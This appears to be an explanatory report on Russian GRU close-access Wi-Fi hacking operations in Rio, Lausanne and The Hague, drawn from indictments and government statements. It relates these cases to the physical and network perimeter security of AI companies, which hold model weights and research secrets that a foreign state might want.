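# Russian military intelligence close-access hacking teams and the perimeter security of AI labs and data centers

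## What a close-access operation is and how Wi-Fi makes one possible

A close-access operation is an intelligence operation that depends on having people or equipment physically near the target. Remote hacking, by contrast, is done over the internet, and the attacker may never enter the target's country. Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, has used both. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence stopped a GRU team that had set up near the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018), a letter to parliament, the officers had equipment "to intercept and manipulate wifi traffic", and the GRU had already used it in Brazil, Switzerland and Malaysia. AI companies have reason to study these cases because they hold secrets that a foreign state might want and keep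 them in ordinary buildings with ordinary neighbors.

*The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018), a post on the intelligence blog Electrospaces, describes a range of close-access methods, from a simple microphone that picks up talk in a nearby building to the capture of emanations, the unintended signals that equipment gives off and that can reveal what it is processing. The study of these signals and protection against them is called TEMPEST. Wi-Fi interception falls between the two methods in difficulty. Its advantage over both is that a team that gets into the network can pass the access to colleagues far away and go home.

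The term "close access" did not always include Wi-Fi. In a 2009 study for the US National Research Council, Owens, Dam and Lin classed an attack through a wireless network as remote. They used "close access" for hardware or software that an agent or vendor installs near the target machine, perhaps before the buyer has received it. The study's chapter on technique, the National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, acknowledges that the two categories can overlap. Governments now use the term more broadly. The Dutch slides on the Hague case are titled *GRU close access cyber operation against OPCW* (2018), and American prosecutors use the same term for teams that broke into hotel Wi-Fi. The broader sense is more useful to anyone who guards a building, because all these operations require a person or device nearby, where guards might notice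 it.

### The GRU and Unit 26165

The GRU is the Main Intelligence Directorate of the Russian General Staff. The UK government's *Profile* (2025) of its cyber and hybrid operations names three units that hack. Unit 74455, also called Sandworm, specializes in destruction and has twice cut off electricity in Ukraine. Unit 29155, which tried to murder the former GRU officer Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, has a newer and less disciplined cyber wing. Unit 26165 gathers intelligence and also steals documents to publish them, as it did with the US Democratic Party's files in 2016. Its formal name is the 85th Main Special Service Center, but security companies have their own names for it, including APT28, Fancy Bear, Forest Blizzard and BlueDelta, which the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, treats as equivalent. The unit is still active. *Russian GRU hackers hit NATO shipbuilder, aircraft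 engine maker, law enforcement agency* (Starks, 2026) reports three break-ins that the security company Symantec traced to it. Midnight Blizzard, despite the similar name, is a different group, which the American and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service (Microsoft, 2026).

### Remote hacking first, then a team

The clearest account of when the GRU sends hackers in person comes from *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets*, an indictment of seven GRU officers in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania that prosecutors made public in October 2018. Hackers in Russia typically researched an organization, its network and its employees first, then sent emails that led recipients to fake login pages. If this produced no passwords, or if the accounts it opened lacked access to the information the GRU wanted, a team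 travelled. With support from colleagues in Russia, the team broke into Wi-Fi networks that the organization or its people used, including hotel networks, and then transferred the access to Russia.

Cost and risk largely explain this order. In an earlier comparison, the National Academies wrote that remote attacks are usually "much less expensive, much less risky, and much easier". A hacker in Moscow loses little if a phishing email goes unanswered, but an officer in a car parked near the target can be caught and publicly exposed. Some systems, however, have no internet connection. The National Academies give the example of a fighter plane's on-board electronics, and expect an adversary's most sensitive systems to be hard to reach in general. Strong protection against remote hacking may therefore give the GRU a reason to send a team in person, if it wants the information badly enough.

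The rule looks more like a habit than a fixed procedure. According to the indictment, one officer, Aleksei Morenets, was in Rio de Janeiro from July 10, 2016 to target the Wi-Fi of anti-doping officials. The earliest probing of the World Anti-Doping Agency's network that it describes came on July 18, and the first deceptive emails to the agency's staff came in August. Either there were earlier remote attempts that the prosecutors left out, or the GRU sent Morenets ahead because it knew that the officials would gather there for the Olympics. *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the case, calls failed or insufficient remote hacking the "likely" reason for the Rio trips and states that the charges are accusations.

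A travelling team, which the indictment calls an "on-site" team, can include people other than hackers. The one in The Hague had two cyber operators and two officers for human-intelligence support, according to *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective*. Close access is an established practice, and Russia is not the only country that uses it. The blog compares the team with the Special Collection Service, in which CIA and NSA officers work together covertly from inside American diplomatic buildings.

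### Why an office network reaches the street

A wired network has a physical perimeter that guards can patrol, and an intruder has to reach a socket to join it. Wi-Fi replaces the last stretch of cable with radio. The access point, the box on the ceiling that connects devices to the wired network, sends its signal well beyond the desks it serves. Plasterboard, wood and plain glass absorb some of that signal, and reinforced concrete and metal absorb much more. The rest reaches the corridor, the office upstairs or the parking lot. Indoors, laptops and phones usually lose the connection after some tens of meters, partly because their antennas are small. A larger, directional antenna picks up fainter signals, so an outsider who has one can connect from farther away than employees can.

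Devices recognize a Wi-Fi network mainly by its name. Access points broadcast the name continually, and a phone or laptop keeps a list of the networks it has joined before. When it detects a familiar name with the same type of security, it usually reconnects automatically. If several access points broadcast that name, it tends to favor the stronger signal, which lets a person cross a large office without dropping a call. Because the name is public, anyone can set up an access point that broadcasts it. Whether the imitation succeeds depends on how else the device and the network verify each other.

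Homes and many small offices rely on one shared password. The device and the access point each prove that they have it without sending it over the air, so an impostor without the password fails at this step. Because everyone uses the same password, one visitor, former employee or infected laptop can expose it, and changing it means updating every device. In WPA2, an older version of the scheme that is still common, an eavesdropper who records a device joining the network can also test guesses against the recording later, so a short or common password gives little protection.

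Larger organizations tend to give each user a Wi-Fi login, which a central server checks. An administrator can then lock out one person without affecting the others, and the logs record which account connected. The device should first verify the server's certificate, a digital proof of identity, or it may expose the user's credentials to a fake network. The Wi-Fi login is often the same as the email login, so an attacker who has stolen a password over the internet may already have the credentials for the office Wi-Fi and need only a radio within range.

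A certificate on each device replaces the password. The device holds a secret key, ideally in a chip designed not to release it, and uses the key to answer a challenge from the server. The device also checks the server's certificate. There is no password for a user to enter on a fake login page or for an eavesdropper to guess. An attacker must instead steal or take over a device that already holds a certificate, which is much harder, though remote hacking of an employee's laptop can sometimes achieve it.

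### False networks, login pages and false directions

An evil twin is a false access point that imitates a real one so that devices connect to it. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* describes a device of this kind that cost about $100 in 2018 and whose buyers included police, security testers and criminals. Once a phone or laptop has joined, its traffic runs through the attacker's equipment, which can forward it to the internet so that the user notices nothing. This makes the attacker an adversary-in-the-middle, someone who can read or alter what passes between a user and a service. Open networks are the easiest to imitate, but hotel and conference networks with a password are not much harder, because an attacker can get the password by being a guest.

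Many such venues also use a captive portal, which The Record's *Russian hackers hijack hotel Wi-Fi networks to spy on travelers, Microsoft says* describes as a web page that users must go through before they can connect. A portal controls who gets online, but it does not encrypt the radio link or give the guest reliable proof of who runs the network. It also gets people used to typing personal details into a page that appears on its own. Browsers automatically test whether a new connection works, and whoever controls the network can tamper with the reply. In a 2026 campaign that Microsoft attributes to a group within Midnight Blizzard, and so to the SVR rather than the GRU, the attackers responded to these tests with malware disguised as a software update.

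An attacker can also misdirect traffic through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a website's name into the numerical address of a computer. Devices usually look up names on whichever DNS server the local router specifies, so whoever controls the router can change the answers. This technique is called DNS hijacking. Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026) describes how Forest Blizzard did this with home and small-office routers. The hackers mostly returned the correct addresses and watched which names people looked up, but for a few selected names they gave the address of a machine they controlled.

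### What encryption and a second login step protect

Wi-Fi encryption covers only the stretch between the device and the access point, so it hampers a listener in the street but not the person who runs the access point. To protect against that person, users depend on encryption that runs from their browser or app to the service itself, marked by "https" in a web address. The service identifies itself with a certificate issued for its name, and an attacker who has only redirected the traffic should not have a valid one. Microsoft found that in the router campaign, Forest Blizzard presented invalid certificates and could read emails if the user ignored the warning. Even when the encryption holds, the network's operator can usually see which services a device contacts, when, and how much data it exchanges, which is enough to learn which cloud provider or remote-access system a company uses.

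Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code or a physical key, so a stolen password alone no longer opens the account. It protects only the logins that require it. If a company requires a code for email but not for the office Wi-Fi, a stolen password is still enough to join the Wi-Fi. The check also happens only at login. Afterwards, the service gives the browser a token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in until it expires, and a thief with the token may need neither password nor code. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the GRU used its router campaign to steal such tokens from users on more than 18,000 networks. According to Microsoft, the hotel hackers persuaded travelers to enter a code on a genuine Microsoft sign-in page, which logged in the attacker's session instead of the traveler's. Passkeys, which replace the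 password with a key tied to the real site's address, protect against imitation pages but do not by themselves prevent this trick, because the page is real.

### Where an outsider can get near an AI company

A spy can get close to an AI company at its offices, at its data centers, and wherever its employees travel. The offices have Wi-Fi, meeting rooms and neighbors. Traveling employees work from hotels, conferences and airports, on networks the company does not control. The data centers, where models train and run, often belong to another firm with its own guards and contractors. A spy's targets would include model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without the company's permission. Spies would also want algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or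 cheaper. These are scattered across code, documents, messages and conversations, so a single researcher's laptop may hold valuable ones even if the weights never leave the data center.

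## 2016: hotel Wi-Fi in Rio de Janeiro and Lausanne

In 2016 Unit 26165 sent officers to cities where anti-doping officials were staying in hotels, first Rio de Janeiro and then Lausanne, Switzerland. The fullest account is the indictment in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, but no court has tested its charges at trial. The accused are out of reach while they stay in Russia, as the news site SecureWorld (2021) noted. The Russian embassy in Ottawa dismissed the case as "cheap spy fiction and fake news", according to a 2018 CBC News report reproduced in Democracy Gone Astray's *Canadian agency astonished to be targeted by alleged Russian cyberattack* (2023). Partial accounts published by some of the victims and other governments mostly fit the prosecutors' version, but they don't establish how the hackers got one important password.

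The GRU was after athletes' medical records. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), based in Montreal, runs a database called ADAMS. It contained drug-test results and the whereabouts of nearly 30,000 athletes, along with their therapeutic use exemptions, which allow an athlete to take a banned drug for a medical condition. On July 18, 2016, a WADA-appointed investigator published the McLaren Report on state-run doping in Russia, and WADA recommended that the organizers keep Russia's team out of the Rio Games. 111 Russian athletes could not compete. Prosecutors say that the GRU stole athletes' records to discredit the agencies behind the ban, and that it began publishing them that September.

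### What phishing had already achieved

Computers at several internet addresses began scanning WADA's network for weak points on the day the McLaren Report came out. A week later, attackers flooded its website with traffic. At the start of August, the hackers began targeting WADA's employees. Ivan Yermakov, an officer of Unit 26165 working from Russia, looked up how ADAMS users recover a lost password, and the group registered a web address that closely resembled WADA's own.

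On August 4 the group sent spearphishing emails, deceptive messages written for particular recipients, to eleven WADA employees. The emails appeared to come from WADA's chief technology officer and asked them to click a link to confirm their accounts. About four did, and the hackers later used the stolen passwords to get into their WADA accounts. The next day Yermakov researched another employee, including on LinkedIn, and minutes later the group prepared a malicious link, which that employee also clicked. On August 9 Yermakov and a colleague, Artem Malyshev, posed as a WADA IT manager and asked staff to update their Cisco software. At least one employee entered a username and password.

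Like the prosecutors, the security firm ThreatConnect linked this remote phase to the unit. SecurityWeek reported that the firm had examined the fake WADA addresses and concluded that Fancy Bear, another name for the unit, had probably registered them. ThreatConnect also found an address that imitated the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which settles disputes over bans.

So phishing worked, but it seems to have given the hackers access to the wrong accounts. WADA explained why in an October 2016 summary, which Infobae's *Cyber Security Update* (2021) reproduces. WADA had set up a separate ADAMS account for the Rio Games and given the International Olympic Committee (IOC) full control of it, including who received a login. A WADA employee's mailbox could therefore contain useful correspondence without giving access to the Olympic athletes' files.

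The hackers got into ADAMS once before the Rio account was compromised. FireEye's *APT28* (2017), a report by the security company that investigated the breach, records that they logged in with a Russian athlete's account on August 10. That account presumably showed little beyond the athlete's own file. Three days after that login, Aleksei Morenets and a second officer, Evgenii Serebriakov, were in Rio.

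In this sequence, only the August trip fits the prosecutors' claim that teams travelled when stolen accounts lacked the necessary privileges. Morenets's first stay in Rio ended on July 19, before the phishing.

### Two officers in Rio and one in Russia

Prosecutors describe almost nothing that Morenets did in July. They say both trips were meant to target the Wi-Fi networks that anti-doping officials used and to keep "persistent access" to them. The Games did not open until August 5, so many of the officials had probably not arrived. He may have been surveying hotels, or breaking into a network early so that the access would be ready when guests came, but nothing in the indictment favors either explanation.

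Morenets and Serebriakov were in Rio together from August 13 to 19, during the Games. Serebriakov was fairly senior, a section chief and a deputy head of directorate, but the GRU still sent him to do field work that could have led to his arrest.

Yermakov supported them from Russia. On August 13 and 14 he researched a hotel chain where officials of the IOC, WADA, the U.S. Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) and the Court of Arbitration for Sport were staying, and where the court had set up its temporary Olympic tribunal. Within minutes he was researching the routers that some of the chain's hotels used for Wi-Fi and ways to break into them, including brute force (trying many passwords until one works).

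Only the radio work required someone in Rio, since a colleague could look up router models just as well from Moscow. Yermakov had also spent much of the previous two weeks studying WADA's systems and employees, so he probably had a good idea whose accounts would be worth having. Among the other officers in Russia, Malyshev monitored malware on victims' networks, and Dmitriy Badin, an assistant head of department, supervised hackers and prepared their tools.

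Remote attacks continued while the two men were away. Between August 14 and 18, attackers made 24,227 attempts from 62 sources to break into a USADA website through SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a site's form fields. They also tried to switch the site's language from English to Russian, according to USADA's logs. The team in Rio was therefore one of several lines of attack that week, which makes it hard to establish which one obtained a particular password.

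### Whose passwords the GRU got, and how

On August 19, about 15 hours before Morenets and Serebriakov left Rio, an IOC anti-doping official logged in to ADAMS with administrator credentials from an internet address in Brazil. According to the indictment, the hackers captured this official's username and password and used them, along with a second set of credentials the official had for the Rio Games, to access athletes' medical and anti-doping information. They exported large amounts of data on August 29 and September 6. The rest of ADAMS remained secure.

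The U.S. Department of Justice says the hackers captured the credentials "as a result of these efforts", meaning the Wi-Fi operation. WADA had given a different explanation two years earlier. In the summary that Infobae reproduces, WADA reported that hackers had sent phishing emails to WADA and IOC accounts before and during the Games, which had "potentially" exposed some ADAMS passwords. An intruder then used one target's credentials to enter the Rio account several times between August 25 and September 12.

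The prosecutors' version deserves more weight because they had evidence that WADA's investigators lacked in 2016, including equipment that Dutch intelligence took from the same two officers in 2018. But the prosecutors do not explain how the team captured the IOC password, or even state that the official was using a network the team had broken into. To get past web encryption, the team would also have needed something like a false login page, a security warning that the official ignored, or malware on the official's device. Wi-Fi interception is plausible, and the timing favors it, but the public evidence does not exclude phishing.

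The case of the American official is weaker. A senior USADA official came to Rio in late August for the Olympics and Paralympics, after Morenets and Serebriakov had left. The official worked over hotel Wi-Fi and Wi-Fi elsewhere in the city. On September 6, 18 days after the pair's departure, the hackers obtained the official's credentials for a mailbox and for USADA's virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection through which staff reach internal systems from outside. The mailbox held more than 90,000 messages, about 10 gigabytes, including summaries of athletes' test results and prescribed medications.

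The hackers took a very large mailbox from USADA, then tried the same credentials on 33 other USADA systems from September 7 to 14. Every attempt failed. Prosecutors do not explain why, but the systems may have required multi-factor authentication, or the official's account may not have had access to them.

Prosecutors have nonetheless attributed the mailbox break-in to the travelling team. *U.S. Attorney Brady Announces Charges Against 7 Russian Military Hackers*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, lists Rio among the on-site operations and states that the team "compromised the email account of a USADA official". The indictment also charges Morenets and Serebriakov, along with three colleagues in Russia, with identity theft over the credentials taken on September 6. That charge is little evidence of how the credentials were taken, because American law can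 hold members of a conspiracy responsible for what the others do to further it.

The narrative in the indictment establishes less than the press release claims. It says that the official used Wi-Fi in Rio, that the GRU had targeted a hotel chain there, and that the hackers had the credentials by September 6. It also says that "a number of anti-doping officials" stayed at one of the chain's hotels, but not that this official was among them. It does not say whether the theft took place on a network in Rio or, if it did, which one.

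At least two explanations could fill the gap. The team may have left behind access to a hotel network that colleagues in Russia then used. That would fit both the stated aim of persistent access and the unit's practice of passing access home. Or the hackers may have phished the official. They sent phishing emails to a USADA board member's personal account on August 19 and 25, so they were using that method against the organization at the time. A third possibility is that another officer, whom prosecutors did not name, was in Rio, but no evidence supports it. The first explanation would matter most to a defender, because it would mean that a hotel network can stay dangerous for weeks after the attackers leave.

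### Lausanne, step by step

The evidence for the Lausanne operation is much better. In mid-September 2016 WADA held an anti-doping conference in a hotel there, where many participants also stayed. One of them was a senior official of the Canadian Centre for Ethics in Sport (CCES), Canada's anti-doping organization, which had joined USADA in calling for a ban on Russia. The official used the hotel's Wi-Fi to work on a laptop.

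Morenets and Serebriakov arrived on September 18 with equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. Both had booked four nights. Serebriakov stayed in the conference hotel, and Morenets stayed in a second hotel nearby, where other anti-doping officials were guests. Staying in separate hotels let them work on two guest networks and gave them an ordinary reason to be in each building with a computer.

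On September 19, according to the indictment, they and their colleagues compromised the conference hotel's Wi-Fi and used it to get into the Canadian official's laptop. They read the official's email and placed, or tried to place, five pieces of malware on the machine. FireEye classifies two of these, Gamefish and X-agent, as backdoors, programs that let an intruder back in. The same day in Ottawa, the CCES (2016) condemned the theft of athletes' data from WADA. The officers had checked in the day before, so that statement cannot have prompted the trip.

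On September 20 the official happened to look in the laptop's sent-mail folder and found a message that he or she had not written. The GRU had already used the official's account to email the chief medical officer of another international sports organization, and the message contained what looked like a malicious link. The forger had tried to copy the signature line from the official's phone but produced "Sent from my SamsunCopenhagen". The recipient would still have seen the official's genuine address.

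That same day, the hackers began using the official's credentials to move from the laptop into the CCES network in Canada. They installed malware there and ran a program that extracted hashed passwords, the scrambled form in which a network stores them. Data inside the program's file indicated that Badin had compiled it. The hashed passwords could have helped the hackers take over other people's accounts, and changing the official's password would then not have been enough to remove them from the network.

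The intruders kept their access until at least October 24, when the CCES took its network offline, 34 days after the official noticed the forged email. It is not public whether the official reported it. In its shutdown notice, the CCES credited the Canadian Cyber Incident Response Centre, a government body, with detecting the attack. The shutdown left the organization without email or internet access, and its experts could not yet confirm whether anyone had stolen confidential data. CCES emails appeared online in December.

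Other governments support the main points. The Government of Canada's *Canada identifies malicious cyber-activity by Russia* (2018) states with "high confidence" that the GRU was responsible for the malware at the CCES. The UK Government's *Minister for Europe statement*, which the British ambassador delivered in The Hague in October 2018, reports that a GRU officer's laptop had connected to the Wi-Fi at the Alpha Palmiers Hotel in September 2016. It is more cautious than the American prosecutors about who deployed the malware, saying it was "probably" someone on the same hotel network. It adds that the infection at the CCES followed immediately.

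The caution is reasonable, because a record of a connection to hotel Wi-Fi shows that the equipment was there, but an innocent guest's laptop would leave a similar record. The indictment's dates are also slightly inconsistent. Its account of Lausanne puts the compromise on September 19, while a later passage on the seized equipment gives September 20 to 22. Still, the officers' presence, their equipment and the rapid spread of the malware from the laptop to Ottawa all support the same conclusion, and no rival explanation has appeared like the one WADA offered for Rio.

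### Why a laptop in Lausanne opened a network in Ottawa

The CCES could choose the equipment and passwords for its office in Ottawa, but not for the network in Lausanne that its official's laptop shared with strangers. The laptop held the official's email, and the hackers obtained credentials from it for the CCES network, which accepted logins from abroad so that staff could work while traveling. The hackers could use those credentials to log in as the official, so they did not need to find a flaw in the Ottawa office's defenses.

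USADA's experience suggests that a password alone may be less useful to hackers than a password combined with malware on its owner's laptop. The hackers had valid credentials for USADA's VPN and the mailbox, but still failed to get into 33 other systems. At the CCES, they had credentials and malware on the official's laptop. A network may check a connection from a familiar laptop less strictly than the same login from an unknown computer, and the malware can use any connection the laptop's owner opens. The two organizations may also have had very different defenses, so the comparison is only suggestive.

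A laptop can also carry an infection home. Fortune's *Hackers With Ties to Russia Target Hotels Across Europe* (2017), a Reuters report, describes a separate case from autumn 2016 that the security company FireEye linked to APT28. A U.S. government employee at a European hotel accepted a fake update for Adobe Flash, a browser plug-in for video and animation. FireEye thought a hacker on the same guest Wi-Fi had probably sent it. Twelve hours later the group logged in to the employee's email. When the employee returned to the United States and reconnected the computer at work, the infection spread to the agency's network. FireEye's analyst declined to say how far it got. Blocking suspicious logins from abroad would not have been enough to protect the agency, because the employee carried the malware past its outer defenses.

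Conferences make such trips worthwhile for an intelligence service. USADA is based in Colorado Springs, WADA in Montreal and the CCES in Ottawa, so a team would need separate operations to get near all of them. In Rio and Lausanne, their officials were staying in a handful of hotels on dates the GRU could learn in advance. The indictment places none of the accused officers in North America. When CBC News asked whether any of the Russian teams had operated in Canada, the national police refused to answer, but the Lausanne operation would not have required a team there.

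Doug MacQuarrie, the chief operating officer of the CCES, told CBC News in the report on Democracy Gone Astray that the organization has since paid for the level of online security that financial institutions use. He added that an intrusion of this type "didn't occur to us at the time".

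## April 2018: the attempt on the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague

Aleksei Morenets and Evgenii Serebriakov, the officers who had carried out the hotel operations in Rio and Lausanne, flew to the Netherlands with two colleagues on April 10, 2018. Three days later, Dutch military intelligence stopped all four in a hotel parking lot beside OPCW headquarters. The Dutch kept the team's equipment and published much of what they found on it, so this operation is far better documented than the earlier ones. But nearly all the evidence comes from the Dutch, British and American governments.

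### Why the OPCW, and why that month

The OPCW implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, for 193 member states. In April 2018 it was working on two matters that could embarrass Moscow. It was checking British scientists' finding that Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia had been poisoned in Salisbury on March 4 with Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union. According to the UK Government, it was also about to analyze a chemical attack of April 7 on the town of Douma in Syria, whose government Russia supported.

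The team's visit fell in the middle of this work. The OPCW issued statements about its Salisbury inquiry on or about April 11 and 12, according to the indictment in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania. On April 18, its Executive Council met at Britain's request to hear more about the case (Wilson, 2018, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Peter Wilson*).

Dutch officials were cautious about the motive. Major General Onno Eichelsheim, then head of the military intelligence service MIVD, noted that the operation coincided with both investigations, but according to Computer Weekly he said that "looking at the technical evidence, it's impossible to be sure". Sherman (2022) goes further in *GRU 26165*, an analysis for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He thinks the team came to disrupt the Salisbury inquiry and that the GRU may have wanted to draw attention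 away from its own failed murder.

Simple disruption is a less likely motive because the OPCW had already sent out statements on Salisbury by the time the team switched on its equipment. Internal emails or laboratory papers might still have helped Russia cast doubt on the result, much as athletes' medical records had helped it attack the anti-doping agencies. Sherman recalls that Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, falsely claimed that a laboratory working for the OPCW had found a nerve agent that NATO countries possessed and Russia did not. Stolen documents could have made such claims seem better supported.

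It is less clear whether the GRU had first tried to hack the OPCW remotely from Russia, as it usually did with its targets. The OPCW (2018) had noticed more "cyber-related activities" since early that year. British officials reported a remote attempt on its computers in April, but they did not give the exact date and attributed it to the GRU's Sandworm unit, not to Unit 26165. A failed remote attempt may have prompted the trip, or two GRU units may have been targeting the OPCW at about the same time.

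### April 10 to 13

On April 10, Morenets took a taxi to Moscow's Sheremetyevo Airport from a street at the rear entrance of Unit 26165's headquarters, and kept the receipt. He, Serebriakov, Oleg Sotnikov and Alexey Minin landed at Schiphol, near Amsterdam, with diplomatic passports. The passports' serial numbers were almost identical, according to DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). One news agency report, Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*, gives their arrival date as April 4, but the indictment and other accounts of the Dutch press conference give April 10.

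An official from the Russian embassy escorted the four men through customs. The Dutch newspaper NRC later identified him as the embassy's head of protocol and reported that he took the team to the embassy, where another official was expecting them. The Electrospaces post *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* summarizes NRC's findings. The four then checked into a hotel next to the OPCW.

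On Wednesday Sotnikov and Minin rented a small Citroën and hid the hacking equipment in its trunk. The team scouted the area around the OPCW and took photographs. According to Dawn, Dutch intelligence was watching the whole time. On Thursday all four men checked into a second hotel, also next to the headquarters. Prosecutors give no reason for the change.

On Friday, April 13, the team parked the Citroën at the Marriott with its trunk facing the OPCW. The MIVD stepped in at around 4:30 p.m., when many of the staff were presumably still at work and connected to the Wi-Fi. The equipment was already running, according to the Dutch defense ministry's press release, reproduced in ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018). Eichelsheim said the team had not breached the OPCW's security. Officials have not disclosed how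 long the equipment had been on or whether it had picked up any logins.

### The equipment in the trunk and the backpack

The most visible part of the installation was an antenna, which lay under a jacket on the shelf behind the back seat and pointed at the headquarters. Sherman describes it as a panel antenna, a flat directional type. The jacket hid it from passersby and would have barely weakened the signal. The shelf was just inside the rear window, which is presumably why the team parked the car with its rear facing the building.

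The antenna was connected to equipment in the trunk that, according to the indictment, could secretly intercept Wi-Fi signals from far away and collect network users' credentials. The Dutch described it as a high-end system that could also identify individual users. The Electrospaces post likens it to an IMSI-catcher, an expensive device that imitates a cell tower so that police or spies can identify nearby phones or listen to a call.

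An operator could control the system from an attached laptop or over a 4G mobile connection. With the 4G link, nobody had to sit in the car for hours and risk attracting attention. An empty rental car outside a hotel usually goes unnoticed. The operator could have worked from a hotel room a few steps away or, in principle, from Russia. Because the link ran over the public mobile network, the OPCW's own network logs would not have recorded it.

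Serebriakov's backpack held cheaper, more portable equipment: extra antennas, two signal boosters and a Wi-Fi Pineapple, a device that can act as an "evil twin" by imitating a legitimate Wi-Fi network. Prosecutors say the team could also have used this equipment to intercept Wi-Fi traffic. It was small enough to use on foot or inside a hotel, where the car's antenna was no help. Security testers also carry Pineapples, so owning one is weak evidence of espionage, but the equipment hidden in the car is harder to explain innocently.

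Eichelsheim also mentioned a technique for infecting the OPCW's network that the MIVD had not seen before, but he did not explain it. The Electrospaces post cites NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden as possible clues. They describe BLINDDATE, a mobile antenna system with software for attacking Wi-Fi networks, which could also be mounted on a drone. One of its components, BADDECISION, used an adversary-in-the-middle attack to redirect a target's web traffic to a server that infected the computer. This apparently worked even on encrypted Wi-Fi. The presentation on BADDECISION dates from 2010, so the NSA had this capability eight years before the Hague operation. It is unclear whether the GRU's technique was similar.

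The joint CIA-NSA Special Collection Service works from American embassies, but the GRU flew its team in, which suggests that it had no such unit permanently at its embassy in The Hague. According to a 2010 NSA slide, the Americans had none there either. A team based in an embassy can work where the host country's police may not enter, but only against targets within range. A travelling team can park next to almost any building, but it leaves records at the airport, the hotel and the car rental company.

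### Two hackers and two support officers

The Dutch presented Morenets and Serebriakov as cyber operators, and Sotnikov and Minin as support from human intelligence, which gathers information from people. American prosecutors made the same distinction less explicitly, placing the two hackers in Unit 26165 but describing the other two only as military intelligence officers who gave support.

The support officers may have come from elsewhere in the GRU. Sherman recounts that Bellingcat, a group that investigates with public data, linked Minin's car registration to Unit 22177, the GRU's military academy. On similar grounds, Lab52's *(Cyber) GRU (V)* (2019), a post by a Spanish security company, lists Minin under that unit and Sotnikov under it with question marks. A car registration is weak evidence because it may only show where an officer once studied. Sherman also warns that outsiders tend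 to overestimate how closely Russian services coordinate.

According to the indictment, Sotnikov and Minin rented the car and also assembled the equipment in its trunk, so their "support" role included some technical work. Dividing the work this way kept the hackers' names off the rental contract and let them concentrate on the network while their colleagues handled transport and, presumably, kept watch.

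It is not public who, if anyone, was helping the team from Russia. Sherman writes that Ivan Yermakov, who had researched hotel routers for the Rio team, also supported the Hague operation remotely. The indictment says only that he supported on-site operations by Morenets and Serebriakov, and his last dated activity in it is from August 2016.

### What the MIVD found

The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* states that the MIVD led the operation with help from the Dutch civilian intelligence service (AIVD) and British partners. Oman Observer's *Dutch ‘thwart’ Russian cyber attack on OPCW* reports that Dutch and British intelligence had been trailing the Russians.

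When the agents moved in, the Russians tried to destroy their phones. They were carrying €20,000 and $20,000 in cash, and they had taken the trash from their hotel room with them. The MIVD put them on a plane to Moscow the same day and kept the equipment. One of the phones had first connected to a network close to the GRU's building in Moscow.

Serebriakov's devices helped investigators reconstruct nearly two years of his travels. The Wi-Fi networks stored on them included those of both Lausanne hotels. Investigators also found a picture that placed him at the Rio Olympics on August 14, 2016.

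Another trace led to a hotel in Kuala Lumpur in December 2017. The indictment lists the hotel but does not name a target. British officials said that Serebriakov had taken part in a GRU operation to collect information about the investigation into Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which was shot down over Ukraine in 2014. They said the operation targeted the Malaysian attorney general's office and the Royal Malaysian Police. The Dutch defense minister, Ank Bijleveld, made the same connection. The Australian Foreign Minister (2018) condemned the operation the next day, citing the Dutch and British disclosures.

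The public evidence is weaker for Malaysia than for Lausanne. A hotel network stored on a device shows that the device was in the city, but no victim there has described an intrusion, as the Canadian anti-doping agency did in the Lausanne case. DutchNews reported that someone had apparently used the laptop to "infiltrate" the Malaysian police and judicial authorities, while the British said only that those authorities had been targeted. The MIVD and its partners may have better unpublished evidence. It is not known what the GRU obtained, if anything.

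The equipment also showed that on April 9, the day before the flight, Serebriakov had searched online for the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland, which tests chemical agents for the OPCW and had analyzed the Salisbury poison. The four men also had train tickets from The Hague to Bern for April 17. Tickets to Bern alone would mean little, but together with the searches they make a convincing case that the team planned to go to Spiez next. The tickets also suggest that the team expected to finish in The Hague within a few days.

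### Russia's explanation

Moscow at first rejected the allegations. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called them "big fantasies", and BBC's *Russia 'tried to hack Foreign Office', says British diplomat* quotes Moscow's reply that they were "not backed by any proof". A few days later, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov confirmed that the men had been in The Hague but called it a "routine trip", according to DW's *Russia denies Dutch OPCW hacking claims* (2018). He said they had not hidden at the airport or the hotel and had visited the embassy, and that it all "looked like a misunderstanding". The foreign ministry described the men as technical experts whose job was to test the cybersecurity of Russian diplomatic missions.

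Some of the facts fit this account. Specialists on an embassy job might well travel on diplomatic passports and have an embassy official meet them at the airport. Testing Wi-Fi security requires equipment that can attack Wi-Fi. Lavrov was also right that the men had made little effort to hide their arrival.

If the men had been testing the Russian embassy's Wi-Fi, as claimed, they would have worked at the embassy. They had instead rented a car, parked it at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters, and aimed a concealed antenna at the building. Embassy inspectors would also have had little reason to destroy their phones or look up a Swiss chemical laboratory. Inspections might explain why their equipment had stored Wi-Fi networks in capitals such as Kuala Lumpur, but not why it had stored those of two hotels in Lausanne that were full of anti-doping officials.

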